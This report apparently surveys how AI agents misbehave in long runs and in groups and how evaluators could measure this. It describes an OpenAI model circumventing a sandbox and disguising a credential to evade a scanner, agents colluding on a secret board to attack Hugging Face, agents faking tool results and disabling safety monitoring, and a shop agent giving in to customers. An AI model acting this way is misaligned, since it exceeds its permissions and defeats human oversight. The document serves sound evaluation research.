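In a simulated hospital system, a subgroup's power depended on its members' roles. Subgroups that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved their aims, while subgroups of department agents often failed. An evaluator might therefore find no harm from one subgroup and a lot of harm from another, even if both were built on the same model.

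The researchers also tested how easily agents believe a repeated lie by having several agents broadcast the same false claim, such as that a colleague was away all week. Belief among the other agents rose roughly in proportion to the number repeating it. When each liar instead spread a claim about a different colleague, belief often stayed low in networks where agents could check with someone close to the source. Verifying claims and monitoring the secret channel both reduced the harm.

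Kumar and colleagues cite *Colosseum* as evidence about long-running systems, but its agents make only one round of decisions after they talk. *Colosseum* shows that researchers can study collusion quickly, but it doesn't show that agents collude more over time. SCARCE gives some reason to doubt that they would. Its agents made many of their deals in private messages, but some of those relationships broke down into bidding wars in later rounds.

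Agents can make private deals even if their operators don't give them a secret channel. Kumar and colleagues recount that OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation turned a shared store of software packages into a message board.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

Most agents deal with people as well as other agents. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, computers and lasting memories, and connected them to the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

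In the first case, a researcher who was not an agent's owner asked it to keep a fictional password secret. The agent agreed but later revealed that a secret existed, and she asked it to delete the email that contained the password. It had no tool for deleting emails, but as she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. After she approved this twice, the agent reset the account without properly verifying that the secret was gone, and lost access to its mail. It had harmed its owner at the request of someone with no authority over it.

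Several other failures began with people, as when agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information or believed false identities. In some cases, agents passed unsafe practices and libellous claims to each other. Shapira and colleagues report eleven case studies in their abstract, ten in the main text and sixteen in their timeline, including four that focus on the agents' defences. Each case shows a different kind of failure, so the evidence for any one kind is roughly one example.

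That is enough to show that such failures can happen, which was the researchers' aim. They did not try to estimate how often such failures happen, and they did not include a condition in which the same agents worked undisturbed. The set-up also made failure easier, because the agents had unrestricted command-line access and could rewrite their own instructions, and the researchers let untrusted people talk to them, against the software's guidance.

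The study provides less evidence about agents acting on their own, because people initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for instructions even when told to act independently. One agent told to answer email kept replying to the same messages until its owner told it to answer only unread ones. A solo test could easily find this failure of competence.

The email reset is different because an ordinary test with one user can't show whether an agent knows whose orders to follow. Reproducing it depends more on adding a second person than on running the test for two weeks. An evaluator could give an agent an owner, have a persistent stranger request something destructive, and compare the result with a test in which the owner makes the same request. Replacing the stranger with another agent would show whether agents are more easily persuaded by people or by each other.

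### Why certifying each model alone is not enough

Suppose a company tests models for use in teams without showing them any cheating by other agents. On Vaid's planted-record problems, GPT-4.1 would do slightly better than GPT-5.6 Terra, cheating 9% of the time compared with 17%, although a gap that small could be chance. But after seeing one accepted cheat by another agent, GPT-4.1 cheats 86% of the time and Terra 58%, so the company could choose the model that is more likely to cheat after a teammate does.

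If ten GPT-4.1 agents worked separately at the 9% rate, an average of 0.9 would cheat. If they instead worked one after another, each saw the accepted work of those before it, and the rate rose to 86% after the first cheat, the average would be about 3.4. Nobody would cheat in 39% of such teams, so an evaluator who watched only one team could easily be misled.

Agents can fail as a group without behaving worse than they would alone. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of 3 to 20 agents tasks in an online role-playing game that no agent could complete alone. The best of four models succeeded in 52% of the main tasks, and less than a third of its agents' actions contributed to success. Agents duplicated work, failed to share information and lost track of joint plans. These results don't suggest that working in a group made the agents less honest, but a model can pass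 a solo test of skill and still be a poor teammate.

Testing every possible team isn't realistic. With four models, there are 286 ways to make up a team of ten, counting only how many agents run on each model, and the mixed town covered one of them. There are even more if teams can also differ in which agent controls the supplies or who can talk to whom.

Evaluators can still learn a lot from testing one model at a time if they vary what it sees. They could show it a teammate's honest work, a rejected cheat, an accepted cheat and a warning, and measure its response to each. Those responses would help them predict which teams are likely to misbehave. They would then need to test some of the riskier teams, because planted examples can't show which agents will cheat first, whether the honest ones will speak up in time or what two agents will agree in private.

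## Has behaviour missed by testing appeared in real use?

Developers have described several cases in which agents did things that earlier tests had not shown. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model in 2026 after it worked around security controls, and customers talked an agent that ran a shop at Anthropic into ruinous discounts. In the largest incident, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The victim was real, but the attack took place during an evaluation. Long running times, pressure and interaction with others each seem to have contributed to at least one case, but the reports rarely include the comparison needed to show how much.

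### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to the model, then withdrew that access after seeing behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed.

OpenAI does not list what those evaluations covered, but it says that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. An evaluator used to models that stop has little reason to check what a model does after an hour of further attempts.

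In one incident, an OpenAI model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. It had been told to post results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the contest's rules, under which entries are submitted on the public site GitHub. The sandbox should have blocked the post, but the model spent an hour looking for a way around it, found one, and published. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. One of those came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest.

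The conflicting instructions explain why the model chose GitHub, though neither set told it to break out of the sandbox. This also happened in an internal evaluation, not while the model was doing a job for someone. According to OpenAI, earlier models gave up on posting to GitHub because they found no way through. If they had tried and failed, the tendency was already visible, and an evaluator who counted failed attempts might have noticed it before a more capable model succeeded.

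The length of a run matters here mainly because it allows more attempts. If each attempt to get around a barrier has a 2% chance of success, a model that gives up after 10 attempts gets through 18% of the time, while one that makes 200 gets through 98% of the time. The second model is more persistent, but it doesn't necessarily become more willing to break rules over time.

In another incident, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and tried to retrieve them. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting a credential, so the model disguised the credential. OpenAI uses this case to argue that each step can look acceptable when the sequence as a whole does not. The example only partly supports that, because the model told the user it was evading the scanner, and a monitor could have raised an alarm from that comment alone.

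OpenAI mentions its most direct evidence about run length in passing. Its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and after it trained the new model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer. This suggests that forgetting was a cause of at least some failures. OpenAI gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the models forgot instructions or how much the training helped.

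OpenAI also turned the incidents into new evaluations, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. To test the monitor, staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which failed only because it timed out, so the low rating fits the command's result better than what it was meant to do. OpenAI notes that a replayed run may not go wrong in the same way twice, so a clean replay is weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

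OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

### An isolated test that stopped being isolated

OpenAI published that account on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, learned about the attack during six days at OpenAI's offices.

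From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking skills. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a target program to obtain a piece of data known as a flag. OpenAI had turned off the usual filters on hacking for the test. The agents were not supposed to have any contact with one another. Some had the same task as others, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

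Many of the tasks were faulty. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. On the evening of 8 July, one of them posted a request for help in the store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

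The agents were surprisingly well organised. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents set up mailboxes and rules for vetoing one another's plans, and some began to sign their messages cryptographically after a case of mistaken identity. Others volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tasks but might teach the group something. Recruiters pressed reluctant agents to take part, and one recruiter told an agent that its own score was already lost, but the information would save hundreds of others.

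The attack began on 11 July. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in.

### What the agents were after

METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring software worked. They had figured out within hours how to compute the flags. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in an unintended way. They hoped to find clues about this scorer on Hugging Face. As far as METR can tell, OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had computed.

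METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
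| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

When the labelling model was limited to one main motive per agent, it labelled the main motive as the scorer for about 60 agents and as solutions or records for about 30. METR adds that these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One gave the task's impossibility and its peers' behaviour as reasons to carry on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human. None did so, in some cases because they saw no way to reach one. Vaid's experiments with faulty programming tests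 suggest that early warnings can greatly reduce cheating, but in this case an honest agent could warn only the board.

Having an impossible task did not always lead an agent to the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, at least 6,000 had an impossible one, and the 1,200 agents on the board equal at most a fifth of that number. Some of the rest may have had small budgets or may never have found the board. Comparing equally stuck agents that did and did not find it would show how much the presence of other agents influenced their behaviour.

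The group took a little over two days to get from the first message to the attack, so a one-day test would have missed it. Agents that reached the board once the attack was under way joined very quickly. An evaluator could therefore give a saved copy of the board to a fresh agent and learn within minutes whether that agent would join, but a group of agents would first have to spend two days writing the board.

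Testing had caught some of this behaviour, though nobody seems to have foreseen its scale. METR's short tests had already exposed GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to cheat. OpenAI later disclosed that agents in training had also been using unsanctioned message boards since May. On 4 July their traffic caused an outage in the shared store, and OpenAI paused several evaluations to investigate. It switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July, which erased the messages, and approved a restart the next day. New boards appeared on 8 July. This recurrence is the best evidence that the boards were not a fluke, since agents built at least two of them independently within hours of each other.

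### How far to trust the reconstruction

METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It had six days, which was too little time to read them all, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, did most of the reading. Its summaries often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they described. One did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code under a harmless description. METR found no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed if the model had. The researchers also had no time to check the labels in the table in detail.

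The transcripts were not wholly reliable either. The agents expected a scorer to read them and looked for ways to fake the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain at least one faked tool result. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious trials, but more skilful ones would be harder to find. Even in an accurate transcript, the reasons an agent gives may differ from what caused it to act.

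OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential material. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and writes that the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. METR also admits that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced its drafting. A reader commenting on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blames OpenAI for these terms and calls for the kind of access and editorial independence that official air-crash investigators have.

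The scope left out how training produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things under other conditions. METR thinks a full investigation should cover both and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### A shopkeeper that gave in to its customers

Social pressure is easier to see in *Project Vend* than in a large group of hacking agents. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack.

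In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, a formula determined how much customers bought, so they couldn't ask for discounts. Anthropic's staff could, and they persuaded Claudius to give them numerous discount codes and several free items, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all of its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and lost money on them.

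The same staff tried from the start to get harmful instructions out of Claudius. It refused these requests, which are the kind that standard safety tests cover, but gave in to a friendly colleague who wanted a cheaper snack. Anthropic suspects that training Claudius as a helpful assistant made it too accommodating. If that is right, a ten-minute test with one persistent customer would have exposed much of the problem. The relapse is harder to explain. Claudius may have lost track of its decision, or it may have received new requests from new customers.

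Claudius's strangest failure resembled one from the Vending-Bench simulation. On 31 March 2025, Claudius imagined a conversation with a non-existent employee of Andon Labs. The next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When staff objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team, then invented a meeting that explained away the confusion and went back to work. In Vending-Bench, an agent built on the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reported its daily fee to the FBI. Both agents built an elaborate story on a false belief, so the long simulation had already shown this kind of failure. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the office episode, but notes that the set-up had misled Claudius about some facts, such as whether it was using email or Slack.

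### New models, new rules and an AI boss

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the months in which the company moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Anthropic also gave the agent better tools, including a record of what each item had cost, and required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business largely stopped having loss-making weeks, and it opened in New York and London.

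Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, partly to put Claudius under more pressure to perform. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. But Cash approved around 89% of requests for lenient treatment. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all of the income from a sale. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Anthropic thinks the profits may have come in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

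Customers could still lead the agents into mistakes. One staff member claimed, without evidence, that a department had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had won the job itself. Another time, both agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, until someone told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

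Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, so nobody can tell how much each change helped. Anthropic's staff also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which the company gives as one reason for the improvement. An agent can therefore appear to become more resistant to pressure during a long run when the pressure has only eased. To restore the pressure, Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal use Claudius, and they found new ways to get things free.

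Andon Labs' later simulations showed the opposite problem, with Claude Opus 5 paying almost no refunds and fixing prices with its competitors. The simulated agent was scored only on money, while Claudius had colleagues to please. The models and instructions also differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast is a reason not to treat either result as typical of an AI shopkeeper.

### The AI Village

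The AI Village, run by the research group AI Digest, is the closest of these cases to the long shared life that Emergence AI tried to simulate, but its agents use real websites and do real tasks. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village* describes how each agent has its own computer and lasting notes, and how all of them share a group chat that human visitors can join. The project began in 2025 with four agents working two hours a day. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich counts 27 agents working eight hours a day. Their goals have included raising money for charity, running merchandise stores and giving one another therapy.

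Most of the recurring failures come from a lack of competence. In the fundraising project, which raised $1,984, the agents spent nearly an hour repeatedly testing file permissions, according to AI Digest's *Unsupervised agents look back on their previous goal*. In the therapy week, which began on 29 September 2025, they wrote a playbook for overcoming their recurring problems. AI Digest reports that the following week they were still blaming software bugs for what were mostly their own mistakes in using the interface. A language model wrote these summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain errors.

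Working in a group made one agent's mistake much more wasteful. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that an agent running on OpenAI's o3 imagined a list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents agreed that the list existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it. An agent working alone could have imagined the same list but would have wasted only its own time.

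A shared chat helped some AI agents score higher in a computer game contest run by the AI Village team. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When the team repeated the contest without the chat, each agent stayed with the first game it found. This is one of the few field results with a comparison group.

The Village can't show whether agents get worse with time, because AI Digest keeps adding newer, more reliable models. In a chess tournament, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches while Claude Sonnet 3.7 played 8. The newer agents also suspect more often that they are being tested, even though they are working outside the laboratory. Early in 2025 some agents thought they were human and planned to attend events in person, but by the end of the year they more often assumed that they were in training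 or under evaluation. On 31 December, one running on Gemini 3 Pro gave the date as "Day 274" of "this simulation".

### What a list of incidents leaves out

Companies write reports about the runs that went wrong. OpenAI describes a handful of incidents without saying how many sessions they came from, and a few failures in 300 sessions would be a much higher rate than a few in 30,000. Long runs will also produce more incidents than short ones, even at the same rate of misconduct per action.

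Published incidents can also understate the problem. OpenAI found its incidents because it was monitoring the model, and a company that doesn't look will have none to report. A growing number of reports may therefore reflect better monitoring, worse behaviour, or more agents. Agent Community (2026), a news aggregator, noted on 23 October that an OpenAI report on misalignment describes agents disabling their own safety monitoring. If so, some misconduct may also go unrecorded because the agents turned off the monitoring. The one-line notice gives no rates or circumstances, so it doesn't show how common this is.

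Faulty environments partly explain what happened. Hugging Face might not have been affected if all of ExploitGym's tasks had been possible, and the GitHub post might not have occurred if the model had received consistent instructions. But real workplaces also have impossible tasks and contradictory instructions, and *Agents of Chaos*, which gave agents real email accounts, found that one persistent stranger could be enough to make an agent misbehave. The faults don't excuse the behaviour, but they do affect how often to expect it. OpenAI could measure their effect by repairing the tasks and running a similar number of agents again, on a network where the agents can reach only one another.

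## How can evaluators measure behaviour that depends on time and pressure?

Rerunning an incident with one fault repaired would show how much that fault mattered. Researchers can study time, scarcity and the presence of others similarly by running many copies of a simulated town that differ only in these conditions. A full experiment at the scale of Emergence World 2 would cost roughly half a million dollars in model calls. Cheaper methods can each answer only part of the question, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises any of them as a test.

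### Eight versions of one town

To learn when agents built on a certain model steal, a researcher could use that model for two of the ten residents in every copy of the town, give those two the same roles each time, and count only their thefts. Emergence AI's first study did not hold roles constant, which may explain part of the change in the Grok agents' behaviour.

The copies differ in three factors with two options each, which makes eight conditions. The agents' history is long if they keep their memories for the whole sixteen-day run, and fresh if the researcher wipes their memories and restores the town every morning. Resources are plentiful if every agent starts each day with enough credits to last until the next day, and scarce if it starts with half as many. Peers are similar if the other eight agents run on the same model as the two under test, and mixed if they run on several other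 models.

Wiping the fresh agents' memories every morning gives them as many days in which to steal as the others. If their runs were shorter instead, they might steal less only because they had fewer chances, a problem that also affects PropensityBench's comparison of agents with and without pressure. Resetting the credit balances every morning helps the researcher tell the effect of time from that of scarcity, because agents in the long runs might otherwise grow poorer as well.

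Evaluators also need to account for other differences between runs. The Emergence World agents read live news, which changes from week to week, but Akkil and colleagues say researchers can turn the feeds off. In SCARCE, the experiment with coding agents that share one machine, Kumar and colleagues used the same minimal scaffold for every model because the scaffold can affect performance.

The table shows invented results, in thefts per 1,000 actions.

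| History | Resources | Similar peers | Mixed peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Plentiful | 2 | 4 |
| Fresh | Scarce | 6 | 8 |
| Long | Plentiful | 2 | 4 |
| Long | Scarce | 14 | 16 |

A factor's main effect is the average difference it makes across all combinations of the other two. The four scarce conditions average 11 thefts and the four plentiful ones average 3, so the main effect of scarcity is 8 thefts. The same calculation gives 4 for a long history and 2 for mixed peers.

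The figure for history is misleading on its own, because a long history makes no difference when resources are plentiful but adds 8 thefts when they are scarce. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. An evaluator who ran only a long test with plentiful resources would conclude that time is harmless. One who ran only a short test with scarce resources would see fewer than half the thefts that occur when resources are scarce after a long history.

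Crossing the factors also requires fewer runs. With ten runs per condition, the same eighty runs can be used to estimate all three main effects, each by comparing forty runs with the other forty. Testing the factors one at a time with groups of forty would take 160 runs, even with a shared baseline, and would not reveal the interaction.

### Why the run is the unit of analysis

Each world in the second Emergence study took about 106,000 model calls on average, which sounds like an enormous sample. But the actions in one town aren't independent. If ρ is the correlation between two actions in the same run, then n actions carry about as much information as

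n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, 106,000 actions are worth about 100. Letting the town run for another month would hardly help, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ. The researcher needs more towns.

The simplest analysis therefore reduces each run to one number, such as its thefts per 1,000 actions, and compares the forty numbers from long runs with the forty from fresh ones. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researcher can shuffle the labels "long" and "fresh" thousands of times among runs with the same resources and peers, and count how often the shuffled labels produce a gap at least as large as the real one. With a single run on each side, there are only two ways to assign the labels, so either side would have the higher number half the time by chance alone, however many actions the runs contain.

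Even eighty runs leave considerable uncertainty. Suppose the standard deviation of theft rates between runs in the same condition is about 6 per 1,000 actions. The margin of error on each main effect would be about 2.6, so the researcher could detect the effects of scarcity and history but not the effect of mixed peers, which is only 2. The margin on the interaction would be twice as large, about 5.3, because it compares four groups of twenty runs instead of two groups of forty. Halving these margins would take four times as many runs.

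Some outcomes, such as a town's collapse, can happen only once per run. If none of the ten runs in a condition collapses, the true collapse rate could still be about 26%, since

(1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05

and a town with that rate would get through ten runs unharmed about one time in twenty. Three collapses in ten runs of one condition and none in another would be weak evidence of a difference. If the condition made no difference, all three would still fall on that side about one time in ten. Pooling helps when several conditions give the same result. If none of the forty runs with plentiful resources collapsed, the average rate across those conditions would probably be below 7.2%.

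The researcher should also choose the main outcome before the first run, because measuring many outcomes makes a false positive more likely. Akkil and colleagues use eleven indicators. If a factor affected none of them, and each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 43%.

### What eighty towns would cost

SmarterArticles reports that Emergence World 2 used roughly 50 billion tokens, or about 6.25 billion for each of its eight worlds. At that rate, running eight conditions ten times each would take about 500 billion tokens and cost about 500,000 dollars, assuming a price of 1 dollar per million tokens.

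The price is the least certain part of this calculation. It varies widely between models, and developers often charge less for text that a model has already read, which would make up most of an agent's prompt. At 20 cents per million tokens the experiment would cost 100,000 dollars, and at 5 dollars it would cost 2.5 million. The token count could also be slightly low, because the Grok world died out on the fourth day. If tokens accumulated evenly, a world that survived all sixteen days used nearly 7 billion.

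Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. A town whose days match real days in New York takes sixteen days to run, so a team that could run eight towns at once would need 160 days for all eighty. By then, AI companies might have replaced the models the team was testing.

The researcher could halve the number of runs by testing only four of the eight conditions. These would usually be the three with only one of long history, scarce resources or mixed peers, plus the one with all three. In the invented results, these conditions have theft rates of 2, 6, 4 and 16. The two with mixed peers average 10 and the two with similar peers average 4, so mixed peers appear to add 6 thefts when they really add 2. The other 4 come from the interaction between history and scarcity, which this smaller design can't distinguish from the effect of peers.

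### Saved states and recorded histories

A researcher can run a town for twelve days, save its complete state, and then run several copies for two more days under different conditions, so the long history has to be run only once. Ten towns with four continuations each, two with scarcity and two with plenty, would take about 78 billion tokens and cost $78,000 at the same assumed price.

The copies also make the effect of pressure easier to see because they share a past. One town might have 5 thefts per 1,000 actions and another 40, with scarcity adding about 5 in both. Differences between the towns could hide that increase if the researcher compared one town with the other, but comparing two copies of the same town removes most of those differences.

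But a hundred continuations of one saved town all start from the same history. If a feud happened to break out on the third day, it is part of all hundred. The method also works poorly for studying peers, because newcomers who replace eight residents on the twelfth day don't share the town's past. And a copy has to be complete, because an agent whose diary mentions an unpaid debt will notice if the restored ledger has no record of it.

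Giving a fresh agent a recorded history is far cheaper. With prompts as long as those in Emergence World 2, testing one decision a hundred times would take about 6 million tokens and cost 6 dollars. Evaluators could test whether a Claude agent robs Flora after reading about the fires, then change one detail at a time, such as whether Flora apologised, to see which parts of the history affect its decision.

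The evaluator also has to decide where the agent finds the record. Kozobarich describes how agents in the AI Village, who work on real websites over many months, write documents about lessons and later rediscover the same lessons. They can search the Village's history but often don't. A test that puts the whole record into the agent's prompt could exaggerate the record's effect, since a deployed agent might never look it up. The evaluator could run the test once with the record in the prompt and once with it in a memory that the agent has to search.

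The history's apparent author may also matter, as it did to some extent in Vaid's experiments with accepted cheats. An evaluator can check a recorded history by comparing agents that read it with agents that lived through the same events. If both groups rob the arsonist at similar rates, the recorded history is probably good enough for testing that behaviour.

### Early pressure and automated auditors

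Evaluators can also save time by creating a shortage on the first day instead of waiting for one to develop. This would work if agents respond to the shortage itself, but it misses any effect of their earlier experience. In the invented results, agents would commit 6 thefts per 1,000 actions in the early shortage, compared with 14 when the shortage follows a long history.

Early results can also make a temporary effect look lasting. Kumar and colleagues found that a SCARCE agent with a larger starting budget won more in early tasks but not in later ones. Adding pressure does not always reveal more behaviour, either. When the researchers counted negotiation time towards the agents' deadlines, some agents avoided negotiating because they thought it used up too much time, so the experiment produced less of the behaviour it was meant to study.

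An automated auditor is a model that tests another model by inventing a situation and playing everyone else in it. Anthropic released an open-source auditor called Petri in October 2025. A researcher gives it a short written instruction, for example to play an employer who is hiding a fraud. The auditor then writes the user's messages and the results of the target model's tool calls. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something else. A separate judge model scores the transcript. In its first study with Petri, Anthropic tested 14 models using 111 such instructions.

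Petri is most useful for finding behaviour that nobody has thought to count. For instance, Anthropic found that some models tried to report wrongdoing that was plainly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. The models may have been responding more to how closely the situation resembled a whistleblowing story than to the harm involved. Agents in a simulated town could likewise respond to a burned house and a named arsonist as parts of a familiar plot.

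Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures one behaviour that the researcher chooses beforehand. It works out what the behaviour would look like, writes many scenarios that could bring it out, runs them on the target model and reports how often the behaviour appeared. One of the four behaviours in Anthropic's first study was sabotage that the target had been told to carry out over a long task. To check the judge models that score the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers labelled 40 transcripts themselves. The best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, which is high, but 40 transcripts are too few to reveal much about rare errors.

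An evaluator could have an auditor model play Flora, a slow manager or nine quarrelsome neighbours within an hour, and see how the target reacts to a feud. This would show little about how often feuds arise, because one model controls the whole society and starts fights to test the target, whereas agents in a town start them for their own reasons.

### Predicting the outcome from the first days

If evaluators could predict a town's outcome from its first three days, they could stop most runs early, and companies could intervene before a group of agents went wrong. Akkil and colleagues think such predictions are feasible.

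But a warning at the end of the first week would have come too late for the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns, where every agent was already dead. For the Claude town, a check at that point may have been too early, because nothing in the published counts suggests that the first week gave any sign of the later deception.

Five towns are also too few to tell a good predictor from a lucky one. Three collapsed by Akkil and colleagues' definition, and two did not. If a researcher ranks the five by an early measurement unrelated to collapse, the three that collapsed will still end up together at one end of the ranking one time in five, and the measurement will seem to predict collapse perfectly. With eleven such measurements, all independent, at least one would appear perfect 91% of the time.

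Each town also had a different mix of models, so a predictor could succeed just by recognising the model. For example, it might link short, aggressive messages to collapse only because Grok writes that way, and then fail on a Grok town that stays peaceful. To test for this, researchers need several runs with the same models but different outcomes. Akkil and colleagues' unpublished repeat runs would be a reasonable place to start, but if the outcomes were as consistent as they report, there would be little variation within each configuration to predict.

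A proper test would settle the prediction rule using some runs, then apply it unchanged to others. If the rule were right about five out of five new towns, its true accuracy could still be as low as 55%. With the eighty-run experiment, a researcher could develop the rule on sixty runs and test it on the other twenty. Twenty correct predictions would raise that lower limit to 86%.

A rule that is accurate in an experiment may still give warnings that aren't worth acting on. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 groups of agents will collapse, and the rule flags 90% of these and 10% of the healthy groups. It will flag 45 groups that would collapse and 95 that wouldn't, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be false. That may be acceptable if a warning leads a person to read some logs, but not if it shuts the group down.

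### What to count

Evaluators can learn little about timing from the total number of violations. For some purposes, the time to the first violation is a better measure, because it can distinguish a model that misbehaves immediately from one that misbehaves only after provocation. This measure is difficult to use because some runs never have a violation and others end before one could occur.

In a hypothetical test, ten towns of agents run for up to sixteen days. Agents first steal on day 1 in one town, on day 3 in two and on day 8 in another. One town dies out on day 4 without a theft, and five reach the end without one. Averaging the four known dates gives 3.75 days, but this ignores the six towns where nobody stole. The standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which, on each day that a first theft occurs, counts only the towns that were still running without a theft until then.

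| Day | Towns still running without a theft | First thefts that day | Estimated share without a theft so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 70% |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 58% |

The final figure is 9/10 × 7/9 × 5/6. The town that died out counts until day 4 and then leaves the calculation, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that it would have stayed honest. The method does assume that its agents were as likely to steal as those in the other towns. If desperate towns are more likely both to die and to steal, the estimate will be too optimistic, so the researcher should report deaths alongside it.

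Evaluators can also measure the daily risk of a first theft among towns that haven't had one yet. If about one in ten of these towns has its first theft each day, the risk is constant and many short tests would find the problem. A risk that rises over time suggests drift or growing pressure.

After the first violation, the researcher can track the number of violations per 1,000 actions from day to day. If agents commit twenty thefts in 2,000 actions on the second day and twenty in 800 on the twelfth, the daily count is the same, but the rate has risen from 10 to 25. Agents in Emergence World 2 were more active by day and more reflective at night, according to 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news site relaying a Euronews report. A researcher who compares an afternoon with the following night could therefore mistake a daily rhythm for a change in conduct. The researcher also needs to track each agent's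 rate separately, because a town's average will rise if its calmest residents die first.

In a staged emergency, the main things to measure are how far the damage spreads and how long it lasts. 24 Kanal reports that in one phishing test, malicious instructions led a group of ten agents to leak information, transfer money, damage databases and recruit others, and that the simulated central bank burned down. A researcher could record how many agents obeyed the message, how long it took one of them to warn the rest, and when harmful acts fell to the level in a copy of the simulated town that was not attacked. If the attacked town had 12, 30, 18, 8 and 5 harmful acts over five days and the copy had 5 each day, the attack added 48 harmful acts, and conduct returned to normal on the fifth day. The researcher should record lasting losses, such as the burned bank, separately because they remain after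 conduct returns to normal.

Where possible, these counts should come from records that don't depend on what the agents say. A ledger shows whether money moved even when a message about it is hard to follow. In the audit by Akkil and colleagues, for example, one agent told others that a proposal had passed, but the proposal table showed that the town had rejected it 37 hours earlier.

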